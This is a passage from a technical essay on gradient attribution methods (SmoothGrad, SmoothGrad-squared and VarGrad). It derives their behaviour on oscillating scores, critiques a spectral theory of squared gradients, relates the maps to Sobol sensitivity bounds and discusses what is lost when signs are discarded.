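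Sarpong and Commey conclude from the error about VarGrad that the method inherits the formal properties of the smoothed model's gradient. One of those properties is linearity, which means that doubling the score doubles its gradient and that the gradient of a sum of two scores is the sum of their gradients. VarGrad is not linear, because doubling the score quadruples the VarGrad map. VarGrad does share implementation invariance, meaning that two networks computing the same function get the same map, but this holds because every gradient sample depends only on the function. Their remark that VarGrad highlights features with locally unstable gradients agrees with the ReLU formula.

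### An oscillating score

Many small kinks close together make a gradient that swings back and forth, and a sine wave is the simplest model of that. For a single feature with $f(x) = \sin(kx)$, the input gradient is $k\cos(kx)$. SmoothGrad damps it by the factor already found from the Taylor series, and SmoothGrad-squared has an exact formula of its own:

$$\mathrm{SG} = k\cos(kx)\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2},$$

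$$\mathrm{SGSQ} = \frac{k^2}{2}\left(1 + \cos(2kx)\,e^{-2k^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

VarGrad is SmoothGrad-squared minus the square of SmoothGrad, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{VG} = \frac{k^2}{2}\left(1 - e^{-k^2\sigma^2}\right)\left(1 - \cos(2kx)\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The exponential multiplies the whole expression in SmoothGrad but only one of two terms in SmoothGrad-squared, because the square of a cosine is a constant plus a wave of twice the frequency. Averaging flattens the wave and leaves the constant, $k^2/2$, which is the mean squared slope over a full cycle.

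At $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the values are:

| Score | Squared input gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin(x)$ | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.024 |
| $\sin(10x)$ | 100 | 0.00004 | 50 | 50 |

For the slow wave, SmoothGrad-squared is mostly the square of SmoothGrad, and VarGrad is small. For the fast wave, SmoothGrad is practically zero, so SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad coincide. Hooker and colleagues described the same situation on photographs, where the squared mean of the gradients was negligible compared with their mean square. The fast wave's SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad values also no longer depend on $x$. They describe the wave as a whole and would be 50 even at a crest, where the input gradient is zero.

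Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad to remove rapid fluctuations in the gradient. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad keep these fluctuations, so a feature that barely affects the score can dominate the map. Consider $f(x) = \sin(x_1) + 0.2\sin(10x_2)$ at zero, again with $\sigma = 0.5$. The second term never changes the score by more than 0.2. SmoothGrad gives 0.88 to $x_1$ and almost nothing to $x_2$, but SmoothGrad-squared gives 0.80 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. VarGrad gives $x_2$ about 80 times as much as $x_1$.

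### A spectral theory of squared gradients

Mehrpanah and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fast oscillations in the most detailed theory of SmoothGrad-squared so far. Their paper appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, before its 2025 posting as a preprint. They take the logarithm of a class probability as the score and decompose it into waves, writing $S_f(\omega)$ for the power of the score at frequency $\omega$. Their formula for the mean squared gradient under Gaussian noise is

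$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla f)^2\right] \propto \int \lVert\omega\rVert^2\, S_f(\omega)\, e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2}\, d\omega.$$

The factor $\lVert\omega\rVert^2$ comes from the gradient and the exponential from the noise. Together they form a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle range of frequencies and suppresses the rest. More noise shifts this range towards lower frequencies. On this account, a SmoothGrad-squared map at one noise level shows only the model's behaviour within one frequency band.

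The sine wave is a counterexample to this. A wave $\sin(kx)$ has frequency $\omega = k/2\pi$, so the formula gives it a value proportional to $k^2 e^{-2k^2\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the fast wave in the last table should get far less than a billionth of the slow wave's value, but the exact calculation gives it 62 times the slow wave's value. In the exact formula, the exponential $e^{-2k^2\sigma^2}$ multiplies only the term that varies with $x$. A pure wave is an idealisation, since all its power is at a single frequency, but Mehrpanah and colleagues use the same idealisation in their proofs.

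The mistake is in their appendix. For each feature, they convolve the gradient with the square root of the noise density $q$:

$$h_i(x) = \int g_i(\tilde x)\,\sqrt{q(x - \tilde x)}\;d\tilde x.$$

They then equate the mean squared gradient with the autocorrelation of $h_i$ at zero shift, which is $\int h_i(x)^2\,dx$. The mean squared gradient is computed at one input by squaring each sample and then averaging, whereas the autocorrelation averages first, then squares and integrates over all inputs. Exchanging the squaring and the averaging turns SmoothGrad-squared into the square of SmoothGrad. Up to a constant, the printed formula is the integral over all inputs of the squared SmoothGrad map at noise level $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$.

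Mehrpanah and colleagues noticed one symptom, which is that their formula takes the same form for every input when there is no noise. They call this counterintuitive and attribute it to placing the origin at the input being explained. But moving the origin does not change the power $S_f$, so that cannot be the cause.

SmoothGrad-squared is the squared gradient blurred across neighbouring inputs by the noise. Blurring only redistributes the squared gradient, so if its total over all inputs is finite, SmoothGrad-squared has the same total at every noise level.

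#### Which conclusions survive

The band-pass description is correct for SmoothGrad but not for SmoothGrad-squared, which has no upper cut-off. In SmoothGrad, a wave of unit height and rate $k$ contributes in proportion to $k e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is largest at $k = 1/\sigma$ and negligible for much faster waves.

One of their two propositions is that SmoothGrad-squared can reverse its ranking of two pixels when $\sigma$ changes. This is true, but the proof relies on the faulty formula and is misleading about the cause. In the proof, a fast feature ranks first under little noise and then fades as the noise grows. Exact calculations give this kind of reversal only when the features' values are close to begin with. For $\sin(x_1) + 0.11\sin(10x_2)$ at zero, the squared gradients are 1 and 1.21, and noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ changes them to 0.80 and 0.61. The fast feature has then lost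 half its value, and more noise would not reduce it further.

Noise can also make the fast feature rank higher. If $x_2$ in $\sin(x_1) + 0.2\sin(10x_2)$ is at a crest of its sine wave, the squared gradients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0, but SmoothGrad-squared with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives 0.80 and 2.

Experiments support the practical warning independently of the proof. Mehrpanah and colleagues show SmoothGrad-squared maps of ImageNet photographs for a ResNet-50 classifier, and the maps differ visibly between noise levels. They also measured this inconsistency on 1,000 images, as one minus the average cosine similarity between the map without noise and the maps with noise. The inconsistency had no clear relation to the classifier's uncertainty, so an uncertain prediction is not a useful sign that the map will be unstable.

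The other proposition concerns Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the input to a reference image called the baseline. The method usually also multiplies this average by the difference between the two images. According to the proposition, the sign of the average can depend on how much of the line is included. This proof uses only signed averages, so the error with the squares does not affect it. The sine wave $\sin(10x)$ confirms the result. On the line from an input at 0 to a baseline at 1, its average gradient is 4.5 over the first fifth and −1.9 over the first half.

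Gaussian noise can also flip the sign of an attribution. The gradient of $0.2\sin(10x) - \sin(x)$ at zero is 1, but SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives −0.88, because averaging over the noise removes the fast wave that made the slope positive. Mehrpanah and colleagues marked the pixels in real photographs whose SmoothGrad sign changed with the noise level, and concluded that a negative sign need not mean a negative contribution to the prediction. The sine example allows a milder reading, in which each sign is correct over a different distance from zero. The function is higher at 0.1 than at 0, and lower at 0.5 than at 0.

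The argument Mehrpanah and colleagues make for squaring also holds in part. Any score can be split into a part that is symmetric around the input and a part that is antisymmetric. Under symmetric noise, the slopes of the symmetric part average to zero, so SmoothGrad misses that part entirely, as it misses $x_3^2$ in the five-feature example. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad both detect it. Mehrpanah and colleagues also note that if a signed value changes sign as the noise grows, it must pass through zero at some noise level, where the map would make the feature look irrelevant. They cite the retraining results of Hooker and colleagues as experimental support for squaring.

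#### SpectralLens and the choice of noise level

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two remedies for the dependence on $\sigma$. One is to choose the noise level at which the supposed filter best matches the classifier's power spectrum, which they find by maximising $\sigma^{5/2}$ times the total of the SmoothGrad-squared map. They report such a maximum for ResNet-50, but the theory doesn't explain it. For a sine wave at $x = 0$, the mean squared gradient levels off at $k^2/2$ as $\sigma$ grows, so the product increases without limit. The maximum for ResNet-50 may arise because they add noise by blending it with the image, which leaves little of the image at high noise levels. The rule is usable as a heuristic, but the theory doesn't support the claim that it extracts the most information about the classifier.

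The other remedy is SpectralLens, which averages SmoothGrad-squared maps over many noise levels drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum. The maximum is set just below the point where adding noise stops having its usual effect of making the classifier's predictions more uncertain. SpectralLens is well defined without a theory of filters, as the mean squared gradient under a mixture of small and large noise. It is therefore unsigned, like the maps it averages. The user doesn't have to pick one $\sigma$, but the result still depends on the maximum and on the uniform weighting.

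A companion map, ArgLens, records for each pixel the noise level at which SmoothGrad-squared is largest. Mehrpanah and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign of high-frequency behaviour, but for a single wave the value depends on where the input lies. SmoothGrad-squared is largest with no noise at $x = 0$, where the slope is steepest, whatever the frequency, while at a crest it keeps growing as the noise increases.

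They tested the proposals by removing and restoring single pixels. A deletion score tracks the model's output while one removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and lower is better. An insertion score tracks the output while one restores those pixels first, and higher is better. The deletion scores on 10,000 ImageNet images were:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 0.213 |
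| SmoothGrad-squared | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-squared, noise level chosen per image | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Integrated Gradients with squared gradients | 0.168 | 0.186 |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a different kind of network from ResNet-50. Squaring lowered the deletion score in every pair, though for SmoothGrad on the transformer the difference was only 0.004, less than the reported uncertainty of about 0.01. Squaring had a much larger effect on insertion. On the transformer, it raised SmoothGrad's insertion score from 0.230 to 0.375, and choosing the noise level per image raised the score to 0.412. The two remedies improved deletion on the transformer and worsened it on ResNet-50. On Food101, a dataset of food photographs, the lowest deletion score was 0.135, again from a method with squared gradients. Mehrpanah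 and colleagues report that choosing the noise level per image adapted it well to that dataset.

These scores are weak evidence for squaring before averaging, because Mehrpanah and colleagues ranked pixels in the signed maps by the negative of the mean gradient, which puts the largest positive gradients last. They justified this with a minus sign in their Fourier formula for the mean gradient, but that sign comes from splitting the transform into even and odd parts and cancels when one evaluates the formula. For $\sin(kx)$ at zero, the formula gives the correct positive slope. Ranking by absolute value would have been the natural comparison. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from squaring each sample and how much from no longer ranking strong positive gradients last. The experiment did not include VarGrad.

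### The mean square as a bound on variance

Engineers were using the mean squared derivative before it became an attribution map. It is one of the derivative-based global sensitivity measures used in sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, credit it to Sobol and Kucherenko, who wanted a substitute for variance-based measures that needed less computation. If the uncertain inputs are noisy copies of one image, the mean squared derivative is the value SmoothGrad-squared approaches as the number of copies grows.

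The link with variance gives the unsigned number a concrete meaning. Let $T_i$ be the variance of the score when only the noise in feature $i$ varies, averaged over the noise in the other features. $T_i$ is the part of the score's variance that involves feature $i$, alone or in combination with others. Dividing it by the total variance of the score gives the total Sobol index, a standard measure of importance in sensitivity analysis.

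The bound rests on the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, by which a function $u$ of one Gaussian variable $\varepsilon$ cannot vary much unless it has steep slopes:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(u(\varepsilon)\big) \le \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[u'(\varepsilon)^2\right].$$

*On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) has a short proof that this inequality implies a bound on the index. The proof fixes the other features and subtracts from the score its average over feature $i$. The difference has mean zero and the same derivative with respect to $x_i$ as the score, so the inequality applies to it. Averaging over the other features gives $T_i \le \sigma^2\,\mathrm{SGSQ}_i$. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, note that no constant smaller than $\sigma^2$ works for every function.

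They also give a lower bound that uses the mean derivative. Measuring the noise from the input, so that its mean is zero, puts the two bounds together:

$$\sigma^2\,\mathrm{SG}_i^2 \;\le\; T_i \;\le\; \sigma^2\,\mathrm{SGSQ}_i.$$

The two ends differ by exactly $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{VG}_i$, by the identity that connects the three maps. SmoothGrad is the slope of the best linear fit of the score to the noise in feature $i$, so the lower end is the variance that this fit explains. The variance involving feature $i$ that the fit leaves unexplained is therefore at most $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{VG}_i$.

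The bounds don't require second derivatives, so they hold for ReLU networks. For $\max(0, x)$ at its kink, the lower bound is $0.25\sigma^2$, the true variance is about $0.34\sigma^2$, and the upper bound is $0.5\sigma^2$. The upper bound is exact when the score is linear in feature $i$ for any fixed values of the other features. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) has an example with two Gaussian inputs in which the upper bound and the total Sobol index both equal one half.

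The upper bound is loose for oscillating scores. In the example $\sin(x_1) + 0.2\sin(10x_2)$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the figures are:

| Feature | Lower bound | True $T_i$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.201 |
| $x_2$ | less than 0.000001 | 0.020 | 0.500 |

SmoothGrad-squared ranks $x_2$ first, although $x_1$ accounts for about ten times as much of the variance. So a low value in a SmoothGrad-squared map guarantees that the feature contributes little variance at that noise level, but a high value does not guarantee that it contributes much. Kucherenko and Iooss recommend the measure for screening out unimportant inputs and warn that it can rank inputs very differently from variance in highly non-linear models.

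In one of their tests, the bound is loose but ranks the inputs correctly. For a product of eight terms with uniformly distributed inputs, which need a different constant from $\sigma^2$, the bound was about 4.9 times the true index for every input. The most important input had an index of 0.79 and a bound of 3.83, even though no total index can exceed 1. In another test, on a function with four inputs, the estimated bounds lay above the true indices except with fewer than 30 samples. Hooker and colleagues used 15 noisy copies. An image classifier may need more or fewer copies than that small test function, but a bound estimated from a finite number of samples is not automatically guaranteed to lie above the true index.

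The main reason to accept a bound in place of the variance itself is that the bound takes much less computation. Estimating the total indices directly from $n$ sampled points takes $n(d+1)$ model evaluations, according to Kucherenko and Iooss. For the image with 268,203 features, using 50 points would take about 13 million forward passes. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives at one point together, so 50 forward and backward passes give the bound for every feature.

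The Poincaré inequality also extends one of the small-noise results. For a score with continuous second derivatives, applying the inequality to the gradient itself gives

$$\mathrm{VG}_i \le \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j H_{ij}^2\Big],$$

with the Hessian averaged over the noisy copies. The right-hand side has the form of VarGrad's leading term, and it limits VarGrad at every noise level. A ReLU network, with its Hessian of zero almost everywhere, violates this inequality.

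VarGrad also has a close relative in sensitivity analysis, the Morris method. Kucherenko and Iooss describe this older screening technique as a forerunner of the derivative-based measures. It changes one input at a time by a fixed step from many starting points and records the mean and standard deviation of the resulting slopes. Users take a high mean as a sign of strong overall influence, and a high standard deviation as a sign that the input interacts with others or acts non-linearly. Later users replaced the mean with the mean of absolute slopes so that rising and falling slopes would not cancel. The Morris method reports influence and variability separately, whereas a VarGrad map on its own uses variability as the measure of importance.

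All these variances are defined for noise that is centred on one input and independent across features. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to change together, so a pixel with a small $T_i$ may still belong to a region where changing the pixels together would greatly change the score.

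## What is lost when the sign is discarded

A score $f$ and its negative $-f$ have the same SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad maps, even though every feature that raises one lowers the other. Users have to get the direction of influence from another source, usually the signed SmoothGrad map. How much this loss matters depends on what a user means by direction, because people want to know several things about a feature and the sign of a gradient gives only one of them.

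### Why no processing can restore the direction

Replacing $f$ with $-f$ changes every gradient sample $g_i$ to $-g_i$, which leaves the squares of the samples and their squared distances from the mean unchanged. With the same noise draws, SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad therefore each give the same map for $f$ and $-f$. Any procedure that inferred directions from such a map alone, whether a simple threshold or a second neural network trained on the maps, would return the same directions for both scores and so be wrong about one of them.

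An unsigned map and the score $f(x)$ together don't determine the direction of a feature's effect, even though the score usually distinguishes $f$ from $-f$. Reflecting the model around the input along feature $i$ gives a new model in which raising the feature has the effect that lowering it had in the old one. Both models give the same score at $x$. At any noisy copy, the new gradient for feature $i$ is minus the old gradient at the mirror-image copy, and the new gradients for the other features equal the old ones at that mirror-image copy. Gaussian noise makes a copy and its mirror image equally likely, so with unlimited copies neither unsigned map changes for any feature, although the direction of feature $i$ has reversed.

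Flipping the sign of any one feature's gradient leaves both unsigned maps unchanged, so the maps don't even show whether two features push the score in the same direction. In the earlier five-feature example, changing the term $-3x_2$ to $3x_2$ has no effect on either map.

Subtracting VarGrad from SmoothGrad-squared gives the square of the SmoothGrad value, from which we can recover the size of the mean gradient but not its sign.

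### One map for both classes

In a classifier with two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so their gradients are exactly opposite at every input. Both classes, such as "malignant" and "benign", therefore get the same SmoothGrad-squared map and the same VarGrad map. In the earlier logistic regression example, the gradient is (0.18, −0.09, 0.045) for the probability of class 1 and (−0.18, 0.09, −0.045) for class 0, and their squares are identical.

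The result depends on using probabilities as scores. The gradients of the two log-probabilities in this example are $0.1w$ and $-0.9w$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. The squared gradients therefore differ by a factor of 81, though they rank the features in the same order. If a network has a separate logit for each class, the two logits can have unrelated gradients and different maps.

With more than two classes, the gradients of all the probabilities sum to zero, but no two of them have to be opposite, so the map for "gazelle" can differ from the map for "zebra". The map for "gazelle" is still identical to the map for "not gazelle", because the gradients of those two probabilities differ only in sign.

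Smilkov and colleagues tested whether SmoothGrad could distinguish two objects in one picture, such as a cat and a dog. They computed a map for each class, scaled both maps to between 0 and 1, and coloured each pixel by the difference. Their network had many classes. If the same test used SmoothGrad-squared or VarGrad on the probabilities of a two-class network, the difference would be zero at every pixel.

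### Three meanings of direction

The sign of the gradient shows whether increasing a feature raises the score. A feature's contribution is positive or negative if its present value has raised or lowered the score compared with a reference value, called the baseline. A feature is evidence for a class if it is associated with that class in the data, whatever the model does with it.

An input's gradient and its contribution can have opposite signs and both be correct. For $f(x) = -2x$ at $x = -3$, the gradient is −2, so increasing $x$ lowers the score. But the score is 6, and it would be 0 at a baseline of $x = 0$, so the present value of $x$ contributes +6. With a baseline of −5, the contribution becomes 6 − 10 = −4, while the gradient stays at −2. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a paper on explaining regression models in geoscience, calls attributing a prediction ill-defined until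 one has chosen a baseline, even for very simple models.

Multiplying the gradient by the distance from the baseline, $(x_i - b_i)\,g_i$, gives the contribution of feature $i$ exactly in a linear model and approximately in others. *BayesGrad* (2018), which explains predictions about molecules, uses this product because a map of gradient sizes shows how strongly each atom affects the prediction but not whether the effect is positive or negative.

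*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proposes a test of whether attributions measure contributions. The attributions of any $n$ features should add up to the drop in the output when one removes those features. If removing a feature raises the output, its attribution must be negative, so no unsigned map can pass the test in general. Even the signed methods compared in that paper pass it for every $n$ only when the model behaves linearly.

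In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable model of chaos, and compared methods using reference explanations derived from the system's equations. They used one kind of reference for gradients and others for contributions, depending on whether the user chose the baseline or the method fixed it. They concluded that the families of methods answer different questions. For some plots they summed absolute values over the outputs, and warned that this discards the sign, the property that most sharply separates the families.

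*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes a similar distinction. In its regression example, the gradient and SmoothGrad gave each linear feature nearly the same attribution for every input, so their attributions did not reflect how much the feature's value had added to the prediction. The paper groups VarGrad with these methods without testing it. VarGrad shares the limitation, but its attributions for those linear features would have been near zero instead of near one.

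The gradient's sign depends on which score one explains. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2025) proves that a feature can contribute positively to a class's logit and negatively to the same class's probability. This happens when the feature raises the logits of competing classes more. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and increasing a feature changes their logits at rates of 1, 3 and 0. The probability-weighted average rate is 1.7, so the first class's probability changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 1.7) = −0.35. Squaring the gradients gives 1 for the logit and about 0.12 for the probability, so the difference in sign is lost.

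### When a correct sign misleads about the data

The sign of a gradient can correctly describe how the model responds to a feature without showing how that feature relates to the class in the data. The clearest cases are suppressor variables, which have no statistical relation to the class but help the model remove noise from other features.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example. The class $z$ is either 1 or −1. One sensor records the class plus interference, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and another records only the interference, $x_2 = \eta$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the class perfectly. The gradient for $x_2$ is −1, so increasing $x_2$ lowers the score. Yet $x_2$ is independent of the class, so it would be wrong to read the negative sign as "high values of $x_2$ are evidence against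 class 1".

In their more general version, both features have Gaussian noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier weights the features in the ratio $1 : -c\,s_1/s_2$, so the sign of the suppressor's weight depends only on the sign of $c$. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, as in one of their plots, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. SmoothGrad-squared then ranks the suppressor slightly above the only feature that carries information about the class. VarGrad gives both features zero, so it doesn't highlight the suppressor, but it also misses the informative feature.

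Finding the association requires data, for example to compute the covariance between each feature and the model's output over many examples. In the two-sensor model this covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that without this step, a user may try to change an outcome by intervening on a suppressor, which changes the model's output but not the real-world outcome.

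Conversely, a feature that carries information about a class can get a negative attribution for that class. Cai and colleagues describe this happening when two classes share a feature that supports the other class more. They argue that this distorts retraining tests that remove only the highest-valued features.

### The case for discarding the sign

Some features have no single direction of effect. In the five-feature example, moving $x_3$ either way raises the score, so SmoothGrad misses $x_3$, while both unsigned maps detect it.

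In their 2017 paper, Smilkov and colleagues discussed whether to display gradients with their signs or as absolute values, and thought the answer depends on the dataset. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient indicates a positive signal for the class. On ImageNet photographs, they judged by eye that absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggested that the gradient's sign there depends on context, since a classifier should recognise an object whatever its colour or lighting. For example, the gradient for a ball would be negative if the ball were dark on a bright background and positive if it were white on a dark one.

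The sign of a gradient can depend on an object's colour, which is a good reason to ignore signs when looking for the region a classifier uses, but a weaker reason to square the gradients before averaging them. Moderate noise doesn't turn a dark ball into a white one, so the gradients for its pixels may well keep the same sign in every noisy copy. They then don't cancel in the average, and taking the absolute value of the finished SmoothGrad map would remove the dependence on colour. Squaring first makes a difference where the gradient changes between copies.

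A digit classifier may distinguish a 3 from an 8 by the gaps on the left side of the 3. Ink in the gaps lowers the score for "3", while ink along the strokes raises it. An unsigned map can highlight the gaps and the strokes equally, without showing this difference.

Researchers disagree about what negative gradients mean. Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, sort earlier work into three positions. Some researchers exclude negative gradients because they attribute them to other classes or to inactive neurons. Smilkov and colleagues decide how to treat them based on the data. Others consider large negative gradients important for the class being explained. Huang and Liu take this third position, and their method averages the absolute values of gradients over noisy copies.

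Their method also uses the variance of the gradients as a filter, multiplying the average by 1 for features whose variance reaches a chosen percentile and by the variance itself for the rest. The reasoning is that the gradient of an important feature swings more widely between negative and positive when the input changes. But at the 85th percentile, which they used for their illustrations, the filter would give zero to $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the five-feature example, despite their large gradients.

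Handling positive and negative effects separately also prevents them from cancelling, without squaring. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) reviews methods that do this, and the same idea works for noisy gradients. For samples of 3, −3, 3 and −3, the positive parts average 1.5 and the negative parts average −1.5. For a steady gradient of 2, the averages are 2 and 0. The two averages show how strong the response is and whether its direction is mixed, and their sum is SmoothGrad.

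### The case for keeping the sign

People who use explanations at work often want to know the direction of a feature's effect. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies about when two explanations of a prediction disagree. Nineteen said that a mismatch in the direction of the top features counts as disagreement. One described two explanations of a loan denial, in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in the first and against it in the second, and would trust the prediction only with the first. Twenty-one participants cared about which features ranked highest, which an unsigned map can show. The participants' examples were features such as salary and credit score, for which "higher" has an obvious meaning, as it seldom does for the brightness of one pixel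 in a photograph.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features, ranked by magnitude, that two explanations have in common. Sign agreement counts only the common features that also have the same sign in both. This measure is misleading for unsigned maps. Suppose SmoothGrad gives 3 and −3 to two features and SmoothGrad-squared gives both 9. Feature agreement for $k = 2$ is 1, but sign agreement is 0.5, because only one of the SmoothGrad values is positive. A user could mistake this for a conflict about direction, but SmoothGrad-squared contains no information about direction. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats zero as a third sign, so a feature to which VarGrad gives exactly zero matches neither a positive nor a negative value.

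On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, Krishna and colleagues found that SmoothGrad agreed closely with the plain gradient but disagreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input and with Integrated Gradients, both of which estimate contributions. This pattern held across their measures and models, and is what one would expect if the two groups of methods compute different quantities.

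SIGN, which Gumpfer and colleagues published in 2023, is a method built around direction. *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations*, the page for the SIGN-XAI-2 software package, describes the method's aim as reducing bias that other explanation methods introduce. Multiplying gradients by the input is one source of this bias. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that if black is encoded as 0, the product can never highlight a black ball on a white background. SIGN multiplies by the input's sign instead of its value, so a brighter pixel does not automatically get a larger attribution.

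The open-source library SignXAI combines this idea with SmoothGrad. Its code multiplies each feature's SmoothGrad value by the sign of $x_i - \mu$, where $\mu$ is a threshold that defaults to 0. For $f(x) = -2x$ at $x = -3$, the default gives (−2) × (−1) = 2, and $\mu = -5$ gives −2. Both signs match those of the contributions calculated earlier, so the threshold acts as a baseline, but the size of the result is still that of the slope. The sign of zero is zero in this code, so a feature equal to $\mu$ gets zero, and the black-ball problem can return if black is encoded as $\mu$.

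The same step cannot restore the sign lost in an unsigned map. Multiplying VarGrad or SmoothGrad-squared by the sign of $x_i - \mu$ produces positive and negative values, but their signs depend only on whether the pixel is brighter or darker than the threshold $\mu$. The resulting maps for $f$ and $-f$ would still be identical.

A geoscience benchmark, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), offers some evidence that a map can be smooth and still keep its signs. It compared several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back to the input one layer at a time. One version gave smooth maps but could not separate positive from negative contributions, because it gives every feature the sign of the output. A version that combines different rules gave smooth, signed maps, whose correlation with the known answer was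 about 0.8 to 0.9.

### How consistent is the direction?

SmoothGrad gives the sign of the mean gradient, but the mean can be positive even when most of the gradients are negative. For example, if the gradient is 20 in 10% of the noisy copies and −1 in the other 90%, the mean is 1.1. The two unsigned maps together give an upper bound on how often the gradient's sign differs from the sign of its mean.

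Suppose the mean $m$ of the samples $G$ is positive, and let $q$ be the share of copies in which the gradient is positive. Dropping the zero and negative samples from the average cannot lower it, so $m$ is at most the average of $G$ with those samples set to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most $\sqrt{q\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]}$. Squaring gives

$$q \ge \frac{m^2}{\mathbb{E}[G^2]} = \frac{\mathrm{SG}_i^2}{\mathrm{SGSQ}_i}.$$

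The remaining copies have a gradient that is zero or opposite in sign to the mean. Their share is therefore at most

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{SG}_i^2}{\mathrm{SGSQ}_i} = \frac{\mathrm{VG}_i}{\mathrm{SGSQ}_i}.$$

The same argument works for a negative mean. This is a case of Cantelli's inequality, which uses the variance to limit how often a random quantity falls far to one side of its mean.

For example, let the gradient be +2 in 90% of copies and −2 in 10%. The mean is 1.6, the mean square is 4 and the variance is 4 − 2.56 = 1.44. The bound is the variance divided by the mean square, 1.44/4 = 36%, well above the true share of 10%. For $\sin(x)$ at zero with $\sigma = 0.5$, the bound is 3% and the true share is about 0.2%. For a single ReLU unit, the bound is exact because the ratio equals $1 - p$, the share of copies that leave the unit inactive and so have a gradient of zero. In the example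 with a mean of 1.1, the bound is 97%, so the positive sign may be unrepresentative.

The ratio uses only the two unsigned maps, so it can show that a feature has a consistent direction but not which direction. SmoothGrad supplies the sign. When VarGrad is smaller than the square of SmoothGrad, the bound is below 50%, so most copies share the sign of the mean.

With a finite number of copies, the bound holds for the copies drawn, under the same conditions as the identity connecting the three maps. It is weaker evidence about copies outside the sample. If 10% of all possible copies had the opposite sign, a sample of 15 would contain none of them about 21% of the time, and a sample of 50 about 0.5% of the time. The bound and these estimates apply to one noise level, since the sign of the mean can change with $\sigma$.

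Anyone who still has the individual gradients can count the signs directly, without further passes through the network. The bound is useful when only the finished maps are available.

### Reading large and near-zero values

| Map | Value near zero | Large value |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gradients are small, or large ones cancel | The average slope is steep, in the direction of the sign |
| SmoothGrad-squared | Gradients are small at nearly all copies | Gradients are large at some or all copies, in an unknown direction |
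| VarGrad | The gradient is nearly constant and may be zero or very large | The gradient varies but may keep one sign throughout |

A low SmoothGrad-squared value means that few noisy copies can have a large gradient. The share of copies whose gradient is at least $t$ in size is at most $\mathrm{SGSQ}_i/t^2$, so with a value of 0.01, at most 1% of copies can have a gradient of at least 1 in size. A high value is less informative, because a gradient of 10 in 1% of copies and zero in the rest gives a value of 1, and so does a steady gradient of 1.

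A large VarGrad value does not imply that the gradient changes sign. Gradients that alternate between 1 and 21 have a variance of 100, but all are positive.

A feature can also have values near zero in all three maps and still account for the whole prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, gives an example in which the score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. If the rise is a straight line, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ moves $x$ from 2 to below 1 in only about 3 of every 100,000 noisy copies, and all three maps give about 0.00003. Relative to a baseline of 0, however, the feature contributes 1, the entire score.

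## What software and published studies compute under these names

A software library's "SmoothGrad" may compute the signed mean, the mean of the squares or another statistic, depending on the library and its default settings. Published papers also give at least two different formulas for SmoothGrad-squared.

### Libraries that square by default

The *Saliency Library* from PAIR, Google's People + AI Research group, has a function called `GetSmoothedMask` that is described as returning a map smoothed with SmoothGrad. By default, it uses 25 noisy copies, noise of 15% of the input range and `magnitude=True`. The README lists the `magnitude` setting without explaining it. When it is true, the function squares each gradient before averaging, so the default result is SmoothGrad-squared. Hooker and colleagues had noted that SmoothGrad's open-source code squares gradients by default. Users who want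 the signed mean have to set `magnitude=False`.

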